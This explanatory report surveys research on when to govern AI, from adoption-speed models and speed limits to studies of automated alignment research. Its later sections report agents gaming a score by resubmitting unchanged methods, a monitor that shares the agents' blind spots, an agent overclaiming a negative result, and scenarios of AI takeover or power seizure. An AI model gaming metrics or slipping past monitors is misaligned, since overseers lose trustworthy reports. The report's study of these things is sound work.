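| 10 | 8% | 21% | 15% |
| 15 | 5% | 53% | 36% |
| 20 | 3% | all | 73% |

Adoption should start slowly and then speed up. The last column shows the model's most surprising result, that faster improvement in a technology can justify slower adoption. A disaster would do more damage because the technology would be more powerful, and a short delay matters less when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

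The slow pace in the table is what a planner who counts all the damage would choose. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt AI too fast, and perhaps in the wrong order, so these results do not support leaving AI to spread under existing rules. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. To correct companies' choices, a government would need to set a separate tax for each industry. If it cannot, it can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. Either way, the rules have to be in place from year zero, when no industry should yet have switched.

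Quiet years may also be less reassuring for AI than they are in the model. The model assumes that if a disaster is coming, it is equally likely to strike in any year, however powerful the technology has become. If the danger appears only above some level of capability, ten quiet years with weaker systems are weak evidence that the next year will be safe. The model also doesn't account for people learning faster by using the technology more.

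Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They find that when the regulator does not know how a company learns or how much it stands to gain, an adaptive speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result. This limit caps how far the company may expand the technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives.

In the model, the company always knows at least as much as the regulator. If the company wants to exceed the limit, the regulator stops it. If the company chooses to stay below the limit, it has either seen a warning or wants to be able to hold back if one appears, and that caution also benefits society. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the policy later. This requires a regulator that can measure how far the technology has expanded and enforce the limit from the start, which few governments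 could do for AI today.

### Extra time has to be used

Slower progress does not reduce risk by itself. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) separates the danger of operating a model, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. If development slows down and nobody does safety research, people spend more months with each dangerous model and still make all the same moves to stronger ones, so the total risk goes up.

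Gan models a company that divides a growing supply of computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and safety research. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than twelve months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. The regulator does not know how much a month of safety research reduces that risk.

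Without any safety research, the final model in Gan's main example would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so the research has to halve the risk nearly six times. A company that put all its computing power into safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the regulator allows another 12, for a limit of 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes (17.2/30), no policy can meet both the risk limit and the 30-month limit.

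Gan also gives a plan that works if the research is at least 69% as productive. The company spends a year entirely on safety while its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. At that level of productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% for full-speed development in the main example. The company's customers get nothing for 30 months, which reduces the value of its services over five years by 13%.

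The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project and is far above the medians of 5% to 10% that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers. Gan shows that the 57% and 69% thresholds stay the same at a lower risk if the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. But the thresholds still depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. A government that expects slow progress to make AI safer is also assuming a value for that productivity, usually without stating it.

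### Paying for a pilot

A decision maker who is not ready to commit can run a pilot instead of just waiting. Tewari models a firm that can install an AI system now, wait a year to see how good AI becomes, or pay for a pilot. The pilot brings in no income, but the firm learns how to use AI and can still decide later whether to install the system. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and the model covers only a company's own profits.

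Suppose an AI system costs a firm 10 to install and would earn 6 this year. Next year's AI would earn 8 or 16, with equal probability. A system installed today would capture only a quarter of the improvement, because the firm would have built it around today's models. A pilot costs 1 and raises the firm's later earnings from AI by a quarter.

| Choice today | Expected profit | Expected profit if next year's AI would earn 4 more |
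|---|---|---|
| Install now | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Wait | 3 | 6 |
| Run a pilot | 4 | 9 |

The pilot is best in both cases. It beats waiting whenever its lessons are worth more than they cost, which in the first case means any price below 2. Faster progress makes all three choices more valuable, but it adds the least value to installing now, so waiting becomes better than installing now.

A government can also run pilots. Through Britain's AI Safety Institute, officials learned to test advanced models before Parliament had committed to a law. A government can also make early commitment less risky by writing laws that are easy to update, as the EU did with the AI Act's computing threshold. For much the same reason, Ritchie and colleagues recommend a flexible regulator for Britain that would work from general principles.

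The comparison with a firm is limited because a firm that waits gives up its own profits, but when a government waits, other people may suffer the harm. A pilot is also useful only if someone later makes the decision it was meant to inform. Britain has had its institute since 2023 but has not yet made that decision.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and others, calls Collingridge's problem the "evidence dilemma". As Xavier (2026) summarises it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, governments that act too early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

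Xavier argues that governments should act now on harms that are already happening, including fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent, even though nobody has good data on how common they are. For emerging risks, Xavier recommends stricter controls that take effect if certain capabilities or patterns of misuse appear, along with a review every three or six months. Xavier has not tested this proposed framework.

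LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for keeping the government's options open. Its argument assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, deep uncertainty about its form, and some eventual government oversight. *Radical Optionality* adds that uncertainty does not make delay safe, though it does make it tempting. *AI as Normal Technology* expects much slower change, but it also recommends hiring experts and collecting evidence now. People who disagree about the arrival date can therefore agree on much of the early work.

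The table applies these distinctions to particular kinds of governance work.

| Work | Can it wait? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules for uses of AI that hardly exist | Yes | Early mistakes would be hard to undo, and harm from a use cannot come before the use |
| Large changes to taxes and benefits in response to job losses | The final decision can, but drafting cannot | Officials can watch adoption, but new schemes take years to set up |
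| Strict limits on the most capable models | Until a trigger, if staff and legal powers are ready | The limits are costly, but a trigger may leave only months to respond |
| Better defences for hospitals and power grids, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | No | Attackers can use a new capability at once, and the measures help against other threats too |
| Action against fraud and non-consensual images | No | People are already suffering the harm |
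| Incident reporting and expert staff | No | Every later decision depends on them |

The last row matters most to anyone who wants to wait for evidence, because someone has to collect that evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news reports, so it misses whatever journalists do not cover. They found in 2026 that people on both sides of the debate supported transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, but that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

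## Whether preparation can be left to later AI systems

Waiting also appeals to some people who expect AI to progress very fast. If capable and trustworthy AI is coming soon, it could do governance and safety work better than people can now, so today's efforts may be wasted.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They describe and then criticise the argument that alignment is the only problem people need to work on beforehand. According to this argument, the most capable AI will take control if it is misaligned, so no other preparation will matter, while people can use it to solve everything else if it is aligned with what they intend.

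MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI soon makes drug discovery much faster, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today will make a difference only until then. But they think the argument for waiting fails when a problem arises before AI can help with it, or when people can solve it only by starting early.

### How much time the help would save

Suppose the help arrives in *h* years and the problem in *c* years. Solving the problem takes *w* years of work that AI can do *k* times as fast, and *s* years of steps that AI cannot speed up. Waiting for the help is safe only if

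*h* + *w*/*k* + *s* ≤ *c*.

The table applies this, using invented numbers, to two tasks that would each take five years without AI. AI help arrives in year 5 and works ten times as fast as people do.

| Task | Work AI can speed up | Steps it cannot | Finished if begun now | Finished if begun in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs | 5 years | none | year 5 | year 5.5 |
| Negotiating a treaty | 1 year | 4 years | year 5 | year 9.1 |

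Waiting delays the drug search by six months and the treaty by more than four years. Even infinitely fast AI would not finish the treaty until year 9.

The world may also need the treaty sooner. Suppose AI help arrives in year 5 and, at today's pace, the problem would arrive in year 15. If technology moves ten times as fast once the help arrives, the problem will arrive in year 6 instead. A treaty begun now would be ready by then, but one left to the AI would not be ready until year 9.

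MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uneven speeding up "asymmetric acceleration". In their example from the Covid pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. The regulators must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings, which may explain part of the delay. Abolishing notice periods would leave outsiders less time to prepare objections, but a government could decide beforehand which periods to shorten in an emergency.

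### Problems that arrive first and opportunities that close

Some dangers need only moderately capable AI. A small group might use it to seize control of a government or an AI company before anyone has built AI that could help prevent this. The group would then own the more capable systems that came later, so nobody else could use them to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes before an AI takeover, since AI could take control more easily with the help of people who already had power.

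Some opportunities to prepare can also pass before later AI systems are able to help. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, which may affect how many armed drones they build later. People need years to learn a subject or reach a position of authority, and an official elected this year may still be in office when very capable AI arrives. Elections and treaties also have stages that must happen in order, though Ord was unsure how much research does.

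People may agree to share power more easily while they do not know who will have it. Almost everyone in the United States might now support a rule against one person taking complete control of the government. Once it is clearer who could benefit from AI, those people will have a reason to oppose the rule and more power to block it.

### Rules for space

MacAskill and Moorhouse count the ownership of resources in space among these problems. They argue that rapid technological progress could make it urgent soon after very capable AI arrives, even though it sounds remote.

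| Question | Answer for space |
|---|---|
| Will the problem arrive before the help? | Claims to asteroids might, but settling other solar systems probably will not |
| Are people setting precedents now? | Yes, since rules for mining asteroids could shape later claims to much larger resources |
| Does the solution have steps AI cannot speed up? | Yes, if countries have to agree on a treaty |
| Will agreement become harder? | Probably, once it is clear which countries can reach the resources |
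| Can work done now improve the help? | Yes, because space law has few experts, and they may not expect AI to change their field |

Nobody needs to decide yet how to divide up other solar systems, and the difficulty of seeing far ahead, which Ord calls nearsightedness, is a good reason not to try. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead suggest that countries agree to send missions beyond the solar system only with broad international consent. This rule, which could be temporary, would stop one country from settling the question by launching first and would leave time to consult better advisers.

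In 2025 they expected major new agreements on space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Countries might easily accept a clause about distant missions, because none of them is close to launching one. But since agreeing would require no sacrifice now, it would be weak evidence that a country will keep to the clause when breaking it becomes profitable.

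Restrictions on claiming nearer resources could begin once a trigger is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest a general trigger for recognising an intelligence explosion, which is met when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. This has the same weakness as RAND's similar trigger, which would not have been set off by the speedup at Anthropic.

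### Agreements that depend on uncertainty

Moorhouse (2026), in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, argues that some agreements are possible only while the parties are uncertain. For example, a homeowner can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes. Moorhouse argues that people overlook such agreements when they take the common view that governments should put off lasting agreements until they know much more about a world with advanced AI and have had time to reflect.

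His main example is a race between the United States and China in which the winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. He assumes that each country values every tenfold increase equally, whether from 10 units to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. At even odds, a country would then value the race as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000.

If *p* is the chance that the United States wins, the two countries would together accept as little as

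10^(4*p*) + 10^(4(1 − *p*))

units instead of racing. Whatever is left of the 10,000 is the gain from a deal.

| Chance that the United States wins | Gain from a deal, as a share of all resources | Smallest share the United States would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 1% |
| 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 95% | 37% | 63% |
| 99% | 9% | 91% |

Learning more never makes a single decision maker worse off on average, but it can make two parties who have to agree worse off. Suppose two countries have even odds today, but next year's news will make one of them a 90% favourite. The gain from a deal will then fall from 98% to 60%, whichever country the news favours.

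These numbers depend heavily on how countries value resources. If value rose with the square root of the amount, the gain from a deal at even odds would be about 49%. If a country valued 10,000 units twice as much as 5,000, it would gain nothing by choosing a deal over the race.

The agreement would also be hard to enforce. No authority stands above the two countries, and a country that became confident of winning would have a strong reason to break its word. Moorhouse suggests that they could inspect each other, as in nuclear arms treaties, and keep their power balanced as they grow. They could also limit the agreement's term (the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years), or have AI systems they design together enforce it. He is unsure whether a deal this important could hold, though more hopeful than not. The AI systems that would enforce it do not exist yet, so the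 countries would have to sign before they could test those systems.

The main objection is that people may give away a lot before they understand its value. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became enormously rich. Moorhouse would therefore consider requiring people to show that they understand a deal, limiting how much of their future wealth they can commit, and cancelling deals that were clearly foolish when people made them.

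He concludes that governments should cautiously allow at least some early deals. He thinks power-sharing between major countries is the most promising kind but also the least practical. His argument covers only agreements that uncertainty makes possible, so it is compatible with much of the common view. Countries could also agree on shares of future resources without deciding how to use them, leaving many of the harder moral questions for later.

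### What AI researchers could do in 2026

The case for waiting depends on AI being good at this work. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether its models could help align themselves. A larger test followed in August.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten known faults in AI models, including deception, invented claims and *sycophancy*, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the AI they used as a researcher.

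For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent reviewed earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

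The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this figure over three to five tests. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one test and none on another would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent had to improve on every test. The rules forbade copying a stronger model's answers or using test data, and the program disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

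For each of the ten faults, the leading method also reduced the fault on a test the agents had never seen. The gains mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents did not remove the faults. In two comparisons on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents' large advantage was in cost, at roughly $4 an hour to run the model, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

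In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training examples for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on safety audits, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet had been working to raise the early version's scores on these same audits, so the comparison probably makes Sonnet's work look better than it was. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

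Cheating was found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A monitor approved the agents' code, but it ran on the same model as the agents and may have shared some of their blind spots.

Opus 4.8 did much worse on research that had no score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for chips. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference. They rejected both submissions, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

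The agents did all the research engineering, including repairing faulty computing set-ups and running hundreds of experiments. Their starting ideas resembled those of the human authors, but they gave up promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried several ways to detect a change in a model's data, failed, and claimed that no such method could exist, which a reviewer called "a huge leap".

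AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious problems in the drafts. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a better approach. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its budget in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

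Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approaches to the questions. Some of the researchers who designed the study, including Kapoor and Narayanan, were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. They acknowledged this and released the reviews. They also could not use Anthropic's strongest model. The company had limited that model's abilities in AI research.

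Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the different results most likely come from the kind of task. Chen's agents could try a method, see its score and try again, while Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as a good answer.

### Judging whether the help is right

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) consider what this difference means for safety. They are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding whether the next AI model is safe enough to use.

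Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a 5% chance that this assumption is false and hides the flaw from every study, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. If the studies are done by AI systems built from the same model, those systems are especially likely to share assumptions. Training them to win human approval may also mean that most of their remaining errors are ones people do not notice.

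In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but a mistaken judgement that a very capable AI is safe could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers the error. Bowkis and colleagues support their view with argument rather than measurement, and they accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Kirgis's reviewers easily saw what was wrong with the two papers, and the agents reported negative results honestly.

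Under the argument for waiting, alignment was the one problem that people had to solve first. These studies suggest that AI can already do part of the search for solutions, at least for faults that people know how to measure. They give much less reason to let AI judge whether the solutions are good enough.

### Laws, treaties and consent

Neither experiment tested AI on a law, a treaty or a public institution. Governance problems are more like Kirgis's open questions than Chen's tests, because no program can score a treaty and the people affected disagree about what a good treaty would do. An agent that can review research and run hundreds of experiments could probably still help a ministry compare foreign laws or find contradictions in a draft.

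Much of the time needed for preparation goes to work other than drafting and design. Faster drafting might have helped with the EU's late technical standards, but national governments would still have had to set up enforcement authorities and hire staff. Even if AI designed a new Thames barrier overnight, the Environment Agency would still need land and planning approval.

Negotiators also have to win consent, even after AI has found the best answer. A parliament may reject a treaty that its advisers consider excellent, and people may refuse to obey an institution they had no part in creating. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis. He believed that the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

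### Getting ready to use the help

Work done now can let AI systems help sooner. Chen's agents could improve the models because people had already built tests for the ten faults. When the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. For a fault that nobody can measure, they would have had no test results to improve. Researchers who hope to leave safety work to AI therefore have to start by finding new faults and building several good tests for each.

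Early work can also change the kind of advice AI gives. An adviser that flatters politicians could make bad decisions worse. Developers have to decide what a model should do if, for example, a president gives an order that may violate the constitution. If only a few company leaders or officials can use the best systems, other people will find it harder to hold those leaders and officials to account.

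MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest speeding up some AI progress now, so that less of it happens at once during an intelligence explosion. That might make the fastest period easier to manage, but it would also start that period sooner and leave less time for other preparations such as treaties and training.

Governments can start with ordinary administrative changes. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Departments need to change their purchasing rules, agree on confidentiality with developers and train staff. If they wait until AI systems can help with preparation, the officials who most need that help will be among the last to get it.
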